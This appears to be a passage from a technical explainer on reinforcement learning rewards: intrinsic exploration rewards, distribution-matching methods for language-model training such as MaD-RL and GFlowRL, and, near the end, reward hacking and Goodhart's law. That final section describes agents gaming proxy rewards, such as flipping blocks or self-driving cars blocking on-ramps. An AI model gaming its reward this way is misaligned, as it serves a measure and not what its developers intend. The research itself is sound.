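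Information gain is also unaffected by pure noise. If an agent watches the toss of a coin it knows to be fair, the observation has an entropy of 0.693 nats, but the agent's belief doesn't change, so the gain is zero.

Not every measure of how much a belief changes adds up in this way. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives an example with four unknown fair bits. One action reveals all four at once, while another reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. Information gain is 2.773 nats for the first action and at most 2.079 for the second. If the reward is instead the sum of the absolute changes in the belief's probabilities, the first action earns 1.875. The second earns 1 for each bit, for an undiscounted total of 3, so an agent with this reward chooses the second action and learns less.

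### The cost of planning over beliefs

A single probability describes a belief about two hypotheses, but ten unknown yes-or-no facts give 1,024 possible worlds, and a belief about them has 1,023 free probabilities. Planning over histories instead of beliefs also quickly requires a lot of computation. With two actions and two possible observations at each step, there are 128 deterministic plans for three steps, 32,768 for four and over two billion for five.

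A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, is a problem in which the agent can't observe the whole state, so it keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. In an ordinary POMDP, the expected reward is a weighted sum of these probabilities. For a fixed number of steps, the best achievable value is the highest of finitely many such sums, so a program can store it exactly. Entropy is a curved function of the belief, so no finite set of weighted sums matches it exactly. In 2010, Araya-López and colleagues extended POMDPs to rewards that depend on the belief. They showed that if the reward is convex in the belief, as negative entropy is, the best achievable value is convex too. A planner can therefore approximate the reward with a set of its tangents and use existing POMDP algorithms with small changes.

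This removes the difficulty caused by the curve but not the one caused by the number of hypotheses. When the unknown facts are the dynamics of a complicated environment, researchers approximate the belief itself. VIME, a 2016 method, uses an approximate probability distribution over the weights of a neural network, so its rewards are only as accurate as that approximation.

### Rewarding skills that a classifier can tell apart

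In skill discovery, the program draws a label z at random at the start of each episode and follows the policy for that label, called a skill, until the end. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced a popular method known as DIAYN, after the paper's title. It maximises the mutual information between the label and the states the agent visits, so that someone who sees a state can guess which skill led there:

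I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) = E[ln p(z|s) − ln p(z)]

In a large environment the agent can't calculate p(z|s), so DIAYN trains a classifier q(z|s) to guess the label from the state. Replacing p with q lowers the expression by the average KL divergence between them, so the result is a lower bound that is exact when the classifier is perfect. The reward for visiting state s while following skill z is then

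r(s, z) = ln q(z|s) − ln p(z)

Suppose the two-room example has two equally likely skill labels. If one skill always goes to room X and the other always goes to room Y, the best classifier gives the correct label probability 1, and each visit earns a reward of ln 1 − ln(1/2) ≈ 0.693. If both skills split their visits evenly between the rooms, the best classifier gives each label probability 1/2, and each visit earns 0.

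The DIAYN reward is another pseudo-reward. Zahavy and colleagues show in their paper on convex MDPs that the gradient of the mutual information with respect to skill z's visit frequencies is p(z) times the DIAYN reward. This reward changes whenever any skill changes.

DIAYN keeps the skill labels equally likely. An earlier method, variational intrinsic control, learns the label probabilities along with the skills. In a comparison on a simulated running robot, it assigned more probability to the most distinctive skills and soon sampled only a handful, so the others got no further training. DIAYN also adds action entropy to the objective, with a weight of 0.1 in the experiments, to make each skill visit a wider range of states.

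Simulated robots trained with DIAYN learned to run forwards and backwards, hop and do flips without any task reward, though no skill made a four-legged robot walk in a straight line. With a task reward added, training that started from the best skill improved faster than training from scratch on all three robots tested. That comparison left out the steps spent learning the skills, so it shows an overall benefit only if those steps require few resources or serve many tasks.

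### Maximising a convex function

Write d_z for the visit frequencies of skill z and d̄ for their average over labels. The mutual information is the average divergence between the two:

I(S; Z) = Σ p(z) KL(d_z‖d̄)

This is a convex function of the skills' visit frequencies. Zahavy and colleagues observe that GAIL, the imitation method that trains a classifier, uses the same function with two labels, one for the agent and one for the expert. The two algorithms look almost identical, but only GAIL's problem is a convex MDP, because GAIL minimises the function while DIAYN maximises it.

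Averaging policies no longer works. In the two-room example, sending skill 1 to X and skill 2 to Y is optimal, and so is the reverse. Averaging these two solutions makes both skills split their visits evenly between X and Y, which gives a mutual information of zero. The meta-algorithm for convex MDPs returns this kind of average. For goals that aren't convex, it provides only a lower and an upper bound on the best value.

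Gradient ascent can also stop at a local maximum. Suppose skill 1 is already trained and now fixed, and goes to room Y in 40% of episodes, while skill 2 starts at 30%. The mutual information is zero when skill 2 also goes there 40% of the time, and rises as skill 2 moves away from 40% in either direction. The gradient therefore pushes skill 2 down to 0%, where the mutual information is 0.164 nats, although 100% would give 0.274. If both skills could keep changing, they would still end up in different rooms, but this isn't guaranteed in larger problems.

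Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features*, raise this problem for a set of policies trained one after another. They note that it may not matter much in practice, since all the local maxima may be nearly optimal, as seems to happen when training deep neural networks. Their lemma establishes the shape of the objective but not how badly DIAYN performs.

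A learned classifier can also keep skills from spreading out. Suppose there are three labels and three rooms, and two skills go to the first room while the third goes to the second. Each skill in the first room earns ln(1/2) − ln(1/3) = 0.405 per visit. If one of them moved to the empty room, it would eventually earn ln 3 = 1.099. But a classifier with no data from that room may give each label a probability of 1/3 there, so the first visits would earn 0 and the reward would favor staying in the first room.

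### Skills at the corners of the polytope

In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) work out which skills the mutual-information goal selects, using the fact that a convex function over a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner. They consider all possible policies and let the method choose how much probability to give each one. Every policy with positive probability then lies at a corner of the set of achievable state frequencies, so it is optimal for some fixed reward on states. Although no fixed reward expresses the goal of having distinct skills, ordinary reinforcement learning could have produced each skill on its own.

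There are normally at most |S| distinct skills, where |S| is the number of states. At the optimum, all the selected skills have the same KL divergence from the average state distribution. That average has |S| − 1 free numbers and the shared divergence is one more, so |S| skills are normally enough to determine them all. There can be more skills only in special cases where extra corners happen to be equally far from the average. With ten states and four actions, there are normally at most ten skills, while the polytope may have about a million corners. Adding more labels only produces duplicates, and for many later tasks none of the skills is the best policy.

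Eysenbach and colleagues also show that maximising the mutual information makes the average state distribution as close as possible to the skill furthest from it, measured by KL divergence. In the two-room example, the even split is 0.693 nats from each corner. If the average were one third X and two thirds Y, always going to X would be 1.099 nats away. They prove that the average is the best starting point against the worst possible later reward, if adapting is penalised by the KL divergence between the new and the starting state frequencies. They acknowledge that this describes an idealised learner, whereas a real one adjusts the parameters of a policy and has to discover how those affect which states it visits.

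These results describe DIAYN only roughly. DIAYN fixes the label probabilities, so the limit on the number of skills doesn't carry over directly, and its action-entropy term pulls skills away from the corners. The 2018 paper reports that on simple grids, the skills divide the cells evenly at the only optimum, and each skill covers its share evenly. Such a skill is not at a corner unless its share is very small.

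### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much influence an agent's actions have on what happens next. The definition treats the environment as a communication channel, with the action as the message sent and the next state S′ as the message received. Belikov defines the empowerment of a state as the capacity of this channel:

E(s) = max over p(a|s) of I(A; S′|s)

In the start state of the two-room example, choosing uniformly among the three actions gives 0.637 nats of mutual information. The empowerment is the maximum, 0.693 nats, which is reached at probabilities such as 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. A grid cell from which the agent can reach four neighbours has an empowerment of ln 4 = 1.386. Noise lowers empowerment from 0.693 to 0.368 if each of two actions leads to the intended room only 90% of the time. A state where actions have no effect has an empowerment of zero.

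Computing E(s) means finding the best action probabilities separately in each state. When the transition probabilities are known, each problem is concave and a standard algorithm can solve it. The computation grows quickly if the designer cares about influence several steps ahead, because the message is then a whole sequence of actions. Four actions and ten steps give over a million possible sequences.

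Once computed, E(s) is an ordinary fixed reward. It depends on the environment and the available actions, and Belikov points out that the agent's policy can't change it. The agent can only get more reward by moving to states where E(s) is higher. This makes empowerment quite different from skill discovery, although both are defined by maximising mutual information.

Large problems usually need an approximation, and this brings back a reward that depends on the policy. Belikov describes training a model q(a|s, s′) to guess which action caused a transition, with the reward

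ln q(a|s, s′) − ln π(a|s)

On average, this is a lower bound on the mutual information under the current policy, which is at most the empowerment. Guessing the action is usually easier than predicting the next state, because fewer actions could explain a transition than there are states the agent might reach. For the uniform policy in the two-room example, a perfect model assigns probability 1/2 to each of a1 and a2 after the agent enters room X, so those actions receive 0.405, while a3 receives 1.099. These values equal the pseudo-rewards for room entropy, because in a deterministic environment the mutual information between the action and the next state equals the entropy of the next state.

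An agent that seeks empowerment may still see little of its environment. Belikov notes that the agent can stay in a small area with many reachable states and keep switching between them.

### Testing whether these rewards lead to exploration

An agent calculates an intrinsic reward from its own experience instead of receiving it for progress on a task. To judge whether such rewards lead to exploration, Viteri and colleagues compare the records that different policies collect. One policy explores at least as well as a second if a long enough record from the first can be used to simulate records from the second as accurately as desired. The simulation can involve chance, but it must produce the right probabilities in every possible world without taking the true world as an input. The first policy is strictly better if the reverse simulation is impossible.

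Viteri and colleagues apply this criterion to a machine with a display and an alarm that may ring once, after an unknown delay, or not at all. The agent's first action permanently commits it to one of two modes. In inspection mode, it immediately learns whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display stays off. In play mode, it doesn't learn this at the start, but the display stays on and shows digits the agent controls and random colours. The agent already knows the rule behind the display, and it can hear the alarm in both modes.

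An agent that inspects can simulate everything an agent in play mode would have seen, by generating its own digits and colours. But an agent in play mode can't work out the inspection result from its record, because after any finite period of silence the alarm might still ring later or might never ring. If the agent inspects with probability s, its error in the worst world is (1 − s)/2, however long it listens afterwards.

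| Reward | How the agent totals it | Best policies |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for rarely seen observations | any fixed number of steps from 64 up | never inspect |
| Prediction error | any discount below 1 | never inspect |
| Empowerment | any discount below 1, or long-run average | never inspect |
| Information gain | any discount below 1, or a fixed number of steps | always inspect |
| Information gain | endless run, no discount | all policies tie |

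The first three rewards fail because of the display. The agent keeps receiving the bonus for rare observations because the symbols keep changing. Each random colour adds 0.693 nats of surprise, although the agent can learn nothing from it, and control over the digits counts as empowerment.

Viteri and colleagues also include information gain among the goals with suboptimal maximisers, but this failure is much milder. In their example, the agent thinks the alarm has an even chance of never ringing, and the total uncertainty is 1.386 nats. Inspection removes 0.693 nats immediately. An agent that only listens eventually gains the same total, so the two policies tie without discounting. With any discount factor below 1, earlier information is worth more, so inspection is strictly better.

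The tie can't occur if there are finitely many possible worlds, the agent gives each a positive probability, and the sets of actions and observations are finite. Viteri and colleagues prove that under these conditions, a strictly better explorer always has a higher undiscounted information gain. The same holds for the total squared change in the belief's probabilities. With infinitely many worlds, the average error can shrink to zero while the error in the worst world stays at one half, as in the alarm example. A designer may or may not care about that worst case, since after a long silence the agent is rightly almost certain that the alarm will never ring.

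Other goals were tested in separate small environments. In one with three states, a test action leads to a state that reveals an unknown fact, and another action leads to a random state. The test always leads to the same state, so every policy that maximises state entropy chooses the random action and never learns the fact. In an environment with five states, the best DIAYN skills together read the unknown fact in at most half of runs. The skills are still perfectly distinguishable, which is DIAYN's goal, so the result is an objection only to using DIAYN to learn about the world. The same is true of empowerment, which measures control.

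All these results concern policies that maximise each reward exactly. A learning algorithm might inspect the machine by accident during training, or fail to find the best policy for information gain.

Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that is higher whenever exploration strictly improves, even with infinitely many worlds. The score is 1 minus a weighted sum of simulation errors. But they prove that no algorithm can calculate such a score to any desired accuracy for every computable policy, so they tried simplified versions on 22 small sets of four or eight possible worlds. They compared policies chosen for low average error in simulating three-step experiments with policies that maximised squared belief change. The low-error policies were better at simulating the hardest four-step experiment in 18 of the 22 cases, tied in two and did worse in two. This is weak evidence that the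 new score is better in practice, because the researchers designed the comparison after looking at the cases, and an earlier benchmark with a criterion set in advance had produced no wins.

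## Matching target distributions in language-model training

A developer who uses a language model to simulate survey respondents or generate training data may care about how the responses are distributed across categories, as well as how good each response is. They might want, for example, solutions to maths problems in five languages, with a fifth of the solutions in each. A complete response is one episode, and its category corresponds to the final room in the two-room example.

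### Separate scores can't request a mixture

If every response in a category earns the same fixed score, the average score is linear in the share of responses from each category. As in the two-room example, no choice of scores then makes a mixture the only optimum. If Hindi responses earn 1 and English responses earn 0.9, a model gets the highest average score by always writing in Hindi, and if both earn 1, every mixture of the two gets the same average score.

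In training for reasoning, a program usually gives each response a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that a model that always gives the same correct response then scores as high as one that divides its responses among all the correct ones. An entropy bonus or a higher sampling temperature makes the choice of tokens more random, but neither lets the developer specify a target distribution, such as 70% of responses in English and 30% in Hindi.

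The dominant training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and scores each one. A response's advantage is its score minus the group's average. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Many versions also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores and add a KL penalty for diverging from a reference policy.

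Training with GRPO tends to concentrate a model on one way of solving a problem, which researchers call mode collapse (a mode is a cluster of likely responses). Suppose a model uses correct method A with probability 0.6, uses correct method B with probability 0.2, and is otherwise wrong. Each option's probability is proportional to the exponential of an adjustable number, its logit. If correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average score is 0.8, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.2. Because the model samples A three times as often, an average gradient step raises A's logit in proportion to 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and B's in proportion to only 0.04. A therefore becomes more likely relative to B, although both are always correct.

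Huang and colleagues prove that an ideal update, which maximises the score minus a KL penalty for leaving the current policy, multiplies the probabilities of all correct responses by the same factor, so A stays three times as likely as B. Ordinary gradient steps on the logits don't preserve this ratio. A penalty for leaving the original model may act too late to help. According to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), the penalty has to be weak if the model is to improve much. A weak penalty pulls the model back strongly only after the probability of the best responses has shrunk exponentially, even with exact gradients and a separate parameter for each response.

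### Rewarding each response for its category's shortage

Each response in a group needs its own reward. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) points out that scoring the whole group by how well its mixture matches the target would give every response the same score, so subtracting the average would leave every advantage at zero.

Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026), in *MaD-RL*, a method from Meta, calculate one as follows.

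1. Sample a group of responses to one prompt.
2. Assign each response to a category by a fixed rule, such as the language it is in.
3. Count the responses to find each category's share of the group.
4. Choose a divergence between the actual shares and the target. Reward each response with minus the derivative of that divergence with respect to its category's share.
5. Combine this reward with the score for correctness and make an ordinary GRPO update.

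The reward in step 4 is a pseudo-reward, which the algorithm recalculates for every group. In the table, p is the target share of a response's category, q is its actual share, and m is the average of the two. Kulkarni and colleagues add a constant to make each reward zero when q equals p. The constant doesn't affect the average gradient. Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of KL(p‖m) and KL(q‖m). It is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.693).

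The last three columns give a worked example for a group of eight responses, with five in English, two in Spanish, one in Hindi and none in French. The target is a quarter in each language.

| Divergence | Reward | English | Spanish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the squared distance | p − q | −0.375 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Forward KL, KL(p‖q) | p/q − 1 | −0.600 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Reverse KL, KL(q‖p) | ln p − ln q | −0.916 | 0 | 0.693 |
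| Jensen–Shannon | ½(ln m − ln q) | −0.178 | 0 | 0.203 |

With forward KL, the group's average reward is −0.25, so GRPO gives advantages of −0.35 to English, 0.25 to Spanish and 1.25 to Hindi. Spanish already has the right share, but it becomes more likely because English has to lose probability and the group contains no French response to reward.

With a uniform target, the squared-distance reward is the same as GAPO's, which Anschel and colleagues introduced in 2025 to spread responses evenly over categories. MaD-RL extends this approach to other targets and divergences.

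The simplest way to include correctness is a weighted average, with weight α on correctness and 1 − α on the distributional reward. Kulkarni and colleagues tried values of α from 0.55 to 0.9. If the distributional reward comes from forward KL and α = 0.8, a correct English response in the example receives 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.68 and a wrong Hindi response receives 0.2. With α = 0.55, the correct English response receives 0.28 and the wrong Hindi response 0.45, so training favours the wrong answer. The alternative is a gated reward, which adjusts the scores of correct responses and leaves wrong ones at zero.

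### What MaD-RL achieved

All the experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model with about four billion parameters. Each experiment had five categories: English, Chinese, Spanish, Hindi and French for school maths (GSM8K) and competition maths (MATH), and Python, C++, Java, Go and JavaScript for competitive programming (CodeContests). The uniform target gave each category a fifth. The peaked target gave nothing to English and Chinese, or to Python and C++, and a third to each of the other three.

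The original model wrote almost everything in English or Python, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on correct solutions in all five categories. They then ran 1,200 GRPO steps with groups of 16, repeating each configuration with three random seeds. For the final test, the model answered 200 new problems four times each, and the prompts didn't name a language.

When trained for correctness alone, the model lost its nearly even split and moved mostly to Chinese on GSM8K, to Spanish on MATH and back to Python on CodeContests. Every MaD-RL run with the uniform target ended closer to that target than the best correctness-only run did.

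The table gives the percentage of correct responses and, for the peaked target, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from that target. Each MaD-RL figure is a median over 12 runs, and the accuracy ranges cover both targets and all four rewards.

| Dataset | Correct, correctness-only | Correct, MaD-RL | Divergence, reverse KL reward | Divergence, squared-distance reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.7 | 80.2–84.0 | 0.0064 | 0.0218 |
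| MATH | 46.7 | 38.1–45.4 | 0.0065 | 0.0291 |
| CodeContests | 37.9 | 31.7–35.2 | 0.0059 | 0.0949 |

A model that wrote a quarter of its programs in the two forbidden languages and divided the rest evenly among the others would have a divergence of about 0.095. A divergence of 0.0059 corresponds to writing under 2% of programs in the forbidden languages. On the uniform target, all four rewards brought the median divergence below 0.005 on GSM8K and below 0.008 on MATH. For comparison, a model that used the five languages for 25%, 24%, 20%, 16% and 15% of its programs would have a divergence of about 0.005 from that target.

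MaD-RL models were 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than correctness-only models. Their accuracy ranged from 0.2 points below to 10.4 points above that of the fine-tuned model they started from. Part of the gap with correctness-only models comes from the target. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 46.5% of the programming problems it attempted in C++ but only 15.1% of those in Go, so a target that requires more Go lowers average accuracy. Kulkarni and colleagues note that they can't separate this effect from changes in accuracy within each language, because each model chooses which problems to answer in which language.

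In a simpler test, the model had to name one of five items, such as an ocean. Every item was a correct answer, so matching the targets didn't conflict with accuracy. Forward KL matched the targets best by every measure, and squared distance was usually worst. The difference comes from how strongly each one corrects a rare category. Suppose a category should have 20% of responses but has 2%, and the other four share the rest equally. If each category had its own logit, the average upward push on the rare one would be 0.18 with forward KL, 0.049 with reverse KL and 0.004 with squared distance. The push from squared distance is so weak because its reward is small and the model rarely samples a response that could receive it.

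In the maths and programming tasks, however, reverse KL had the lowest median divergence in five of six cases, and the experiments don't show why the order changed. The weight on correctness affected the divergence about as much as the choice of reward did. The evidence against squared distance is therefore fairly strong, but the ranking of the other three could easily change on another task.

### Small groups and missing categories

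The shares in a group of 16 are noisy, and counting a response in its own category's share also biases the reward. Suppose the target is 90% for one category and 10% for the other, and the model already matches it. The expected share of a response's own category is then 1/16 + (15/16) × 0.9 = 0.906 for the common category and 1/16 + (15/16) × 0.1 = 0.156 for the rare one. The squared-distance reward therefore averages −0.006 for common responses and −0.056 for rare ones, so training moves the rare category below its 10% target.

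Arabi and colleagues correct this by comparing each response with the other members of its group. Subtracting the group average brings back a smaller push towards concentration. They prove that, for a model that can produce any distribution, this shifts the optimum by at most 1/(G − 2), where G is the group size and the shift is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The limit is 0.016 for groups of 64 and 0.071 for groups of 16.

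One test of the method used a model that could describe distributions correctly but not sample from them. When the prompt asked for a flip of a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, the model answered heads with probability 67.8%. After training, this fell to 4.1%, still about eight times the requested rate.

A missing category is a more serious problem for MaD-RL, because only a sampled response can receive a reward. If a category's share has fallen to 2%, a group of 16 responses contains no example of it 72% of the time. If every response in the group belongs to the same category, they all get the same distributional reward, which becomes zero when GRPO subtracts the group's average. In some of Kulkarni and colleagues' runs, a requested category fell below 2% of responses. The initial fine-tuning made all the categories available at the start but didn't guarantee that they would stay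 available.

The developer also has to list the categories in advance and write a rule that recognises them. This is easy for languages but harder for styles or solution methods. In the experiments, the target applied to each prompt separately, so the model had to be able to answer each problem in all the requested languages. Kulkarni and colleagues describe a version that counts categories across a batch of prompts, which suits a developer who cares only about the overall mixture.

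### Sampling in proportion to exponentiated reward

Other methods need no list of categories, because they derive the target from the reward. The target π\* is the best policy for reward with a KL penalty, which gives each complete response y a probability of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z, where π₀ is the reference model. The training method comes from generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which learn to sample objects in proportion to a reward. For each sampled response, training reduces the square of the gap

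ln Z + ln [π(y)/π₀(y)] − r(y)/β

The gap is zero for every response only if π equals π\*. In the two-room example with a uniform reference policy, β = 1 and a reward of 1 for room Y, ln Z is 0.453. Before training, the gap is 0.453 for the two actions that lead to X and −0.547 for a3, so training makes a3 more likely.

Since Z is a sum over all possible responses, nobody can calculate it exactly for a language model. *FlowRL* (2025) trains a small extra network to predict ln Z for each prompt. The paper reports average improvements on maths benchmarks of 10.0% over GRPO and 5.1% over PPO.

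In the Microsoft paper *GFlowRL* (July 2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues found that this extra network doesn't help. Replacing its predictions with random numbers changed average accuracy from 35.6% to 36.2%. The network also made training unstable. In FlowRL's public training log, the gradient's size exceeded one million in 55 of 421 steps. Under GRPO and GFlowRL, it never exceeded 6.2. GFlowRL instead estimates ln Z by averaging r(y)/β − ln [π(y)/π₀(y)] over the group. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way reached a rating of 2048 on the programming site Codeforces, 144 points above a FlowRL model of the same size. The rating measures success, so it doesn't show that the model finds more kinds of solution.

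GFlowRL is closer to ordinary reinforcement learning than its origin suggests. If we hold the estimate of ln Z fixed and differentiate the squared gap, we get a policy-gradient update for the reward r(y)/β − ln [π(y)/π₀(y)], with the group average subtracted. Apart from some adjustments for stability, the update is GRPO with a KL penalty in the reward, and on average it reduces KL(π‖π\*).

One of those adjustments changes the target. GFlowRL divides the log-probability ratio by the response length. If all responses have 1,000 tokens, this has the same effect as dividing β by 1,000, so the actual target favours higher rewards far more strongly than the target in the formula does.

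*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, May 2026) adds a different term to GRPO. Within each group, each response's target share is proportional to its exponentiated reward. Suppose three responses have rewards 1, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their target shares are 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. If the model's relative probabilities for them are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the added term raises the probability of the second correct response and lowers that of the first. The method computes these relative probabilities from each response's average log-probability per token, so that long responses don't automatically get tiny ones.

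The method was tested on optimisation problems such as finding short routes, where many answers are valid but few are nearly optimal. Its answers had an average quality of 43.9% on text problems, compared with 40.1% for GRPO, and 43.1% on problems with images, compared with 38.4% for GRPO. The reported gains on other work were 2.0% in mathematical reasoning and 2.3% on other kinds of task. This is reasonable evidence that the extra term helps the model find better solutions.

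### Why reverse KL can both keep modes and lose them

The two 2026 papers disagree about why such methods work. Liu and colleagues write that minimising reverse KL, KL(π‖π\*), encourages the policy to cover all high-reward modes in proportion. Li and colleagues attribute GRPO's collapse to reverse KL and say that FlowRL has the same weakness. Liu and colleagues are right about the exact optimum, but a model can still lose modes if it is restricted or trained for a finite time.

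If a model can represent any distribution and training finds the best one, minimizing the divergence in either direction gives the same result, because the divergence is zero only when π equals π\*. With correctness scores, π\* keeps every correct response. In Dymetman's example, the reference model assigns probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18 to three correct responses and the remaining 0.50 to wrong ones. As β approaches zero, the probabilities of the correct responses under π\* approach 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, which are the reference probabilities rescaled to sum to 1 after the wrong responses are removed. Li and colleagues' argument that the target is a single best response without an entropy bonus holds only if one response scores higher than all the others.

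However, the target can itself be very uneven. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that optimising this objective correctly often reduces diversity. If the reference model produces one correct method 99 times as often as another, so does π\*. Small differences in reward can also make the target uneven. If β = 0.01 and two methods that are equally common under the reference model earn 1 and 0.9, π\* produces the better one exp(10), or about 22,000, times as often.

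Reversing the penalty to β KL(π₀‖π) doesn't remove the problem. In this example, a bound in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) limits the worse method to 5% of responses. GX-Chen and colleagues instead rescale the rewards so that the target gives substantial probability to all high-reward responses, and report that this works with a penalty in either direction.

The direction of the divergence from the target matters when the model can't represent the target. Suppose the target gives 49.5% to each of two correct methods and 1% to a wrong answer. A very limited model can either use the first method 98% of the time and each of the other two options 1% of the time, or use all three equally often.

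| Policy | Reverse KL, KL(π‖π\*) | Forward KL, KL(π\*‖π) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost always the first method | 0.63 | 1.59 |
| Even choice among all three | 0.91 | 0.36 |

Reverse KL mainly penalises responses that are unlikely under the target, so it is lower for the policy that drops a correct method. Forward KL is lower for the policy that is wrong a third of the time, because it mainly penalises giving too little probability to responses that are likely under the target.

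Dymetman shows both effects in a small trained model. The model writes sequences of three symbols from an alphabet of three, and a sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct, but the model chooses the last symbol based only on the middle one. Training on reward with a KL penalty put 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat a single symbol when β = 0.2, and on just one of them when β = 0.1. Training with forward KL produced much more varied sequences, but only 39% were correct, compared with 35% before training.

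Dymetman attributes the collapse mainly to the model's limitations, but these explain only part of it. A model of this kind can produce at most three sequences if it is always correct, because each middle symbol has to determine the last one. Dividing its probability among three sequences would be just as correct as using one, and closer to the reference model. The fall from three sequences to one therefore happened because training failed to find the optimum. Dymetman also reports that an unrestricted model, which can represent the target exactly, still collapsed when β was small. Starting from a solution for a larger β reduced the collapse considerably.

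Forward KL is also harder to use, because it is an average over samples from a target that nobody can sample directly. *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead takes samples from the current model and weights each by how much more likely it is under the target than under the model. But the weights in each group of samples add up to 1, so even a group of wrong answers gets reinforced. The paper subtracts a baseline from the weights to correct for this.

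Li and colleagues describe their extra term as an approximation to forward KL, but they use squared error, and only on responses sampled from the current model. The term can restore balance among those responses, but it can't reward a method that the model has stopped using. Exact forward KL, by contrast, becomes infinite if the model gives such a method zero probability. Their experiments therefore support balancing the responses within a group, but provide little evidence about which direction of KL is better.

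### Entropy lost through sampling noise

Repeated training on a model's own samples can also reduce variety even when every response earns the same reward. Huang and colleagues study this case with a reward of 1 for every response, which makes the average update zero. Suppose the model chooses A or B with equal probability, and training on one sample raises the chosen option's probability from 0.5 to 0.6. The average probability of A is still 0.5, but the entropy has fallen from 0.693 to 0.673 whichever option the model sampled. If the next step is equally likely to raise or lower the chosen option's probability by 0.1, the average entropy falls to 0.652.

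Huang and colleagues call this variance accumulation. It is another case of Jensen's inequality, because entropy is concave. Each update also changes the distribution from which the model draws its next samples, so nothing returns the model to its starting point. They observed the same decline in entropy when every response received a reward of −1, which would seem to make the model's most probable responses less likely. In reinforcement learning, subtracting an average score to reduce noise slowed the loss of entropy.

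The theorem requires entropy to be concave in the model's parameters along each possible update. For two options controlled by a logit, entropy stops being concave once the more likely option's probability exceeds about 0.82. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining how a collapse can begin than for explaining its final stages.

Falling entropy doesn't always mean that correct answers have become less varied. If a model is correct with probability ρ, its entropy is

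H = h(ρ) + ρH⁺ + (1 − ρ)H⁻

where h(ρ) is the entropy of whether the answer is correct, and H⁺ and H⁻ are the entropies among correct and among wrong responses. Huang and colleagues found that wrong responses were usually several times more varied. If H⁺ is 20 nats and H⁻ is 100, raising accuracy from 30% to 70% lowers the total from 76.6 to 44.6 nats without any change among the correct responses. A developer who is worried about mode collapse should therefore measure H⁺ instead of total entropy.

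This suggests penalising only changes in the distribution of correct responses. Huang and colleagues measure how much more likely each sampled correct response has become since the start of training, and penalise differences from the average for correct responses. The model can make all correct responses more likely without a penalty, but not some at the expense of others. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH, their method kept responses about as varied as an ordinary KL penalty did and gave higher accuracy. Models trained without any penalty did better on problems similar to the training set but collapsed on much harder ones, even with many attempts per problem.

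*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a similar penalty in an artificial task with several correct solutions. At comparable accuracy, a model trained with this penalty found more of the correct solutions in 64 attempts than one trained with an entropy bonus or with an ordinary forward KL, reverse KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty. The penalty's divergence runs in the opposite direction to the one Huang and colleagues use, so the benefit probably comes from comparing only correct responses. Both penalties favour the reference model's existing mixture of correct solutions. If 99% of those solutions are in English, a developer who wants half in Hindi still has to specify that target.

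## Limiting reward hacking by constraining visit frequencies

A penalty for leaving a reference policy can keep a language model's responses varied, and developers also use such penalties for safety. The reward an agent trains on is usually only a proxy for what its designer wants, and the proxy is most reliable for familiar behaviour. A penalty can apply to the agent's action probabilities at each step or to its visit frequencies. In a long task, tiny changes in action probabilities can add up to a large change in visit frequencies, so a per-step penalty may fail to prevent the behaviour the developer wanted to avoid.

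### Two definitions of reward hacking

Reward hacking is behaviour that scores better on the stated (proxy) reward but worse on the intended (true) reward. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) applies this definition to a single training update, which counts as reward hacking if it raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward. In one of the paper's examples, an agent should stack blocks, but its reward depends on the height of a block's bottom face, so it can learn to flip the block over instead.

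In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimised for a proxy reward earns less true reward than a base policy, such as typical human behaviour. One of their examples is a simulated highway with a few self-driving cars among human drivers. The designer wants short commutes and uses average speed as the proxy, which works well for ordinary driving. When trained on average speed alone, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway moved faster, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

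Comparing with a base policy is useful because almost every proxy reward can be hacked somewhere in the space of policies. The proxy and the true reward are both linear functions of the visit frequencies, so unless they rank all policies in the same order, some change in the frequencies will usually raise the proxy and lower the true reward.

### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people optimise it. Karwowski and colleagues explain it geometrically, using the polytope of visit frequencies. Suppose an agent chooses once among three actions, with proxy rewards of 5, 4 and 0 and true rewards of 4, 5 and 0. It starts by choosing each action with equal probability, then follows steepest ascent, which moves the frequencies in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

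| Probabilities of the three actions | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
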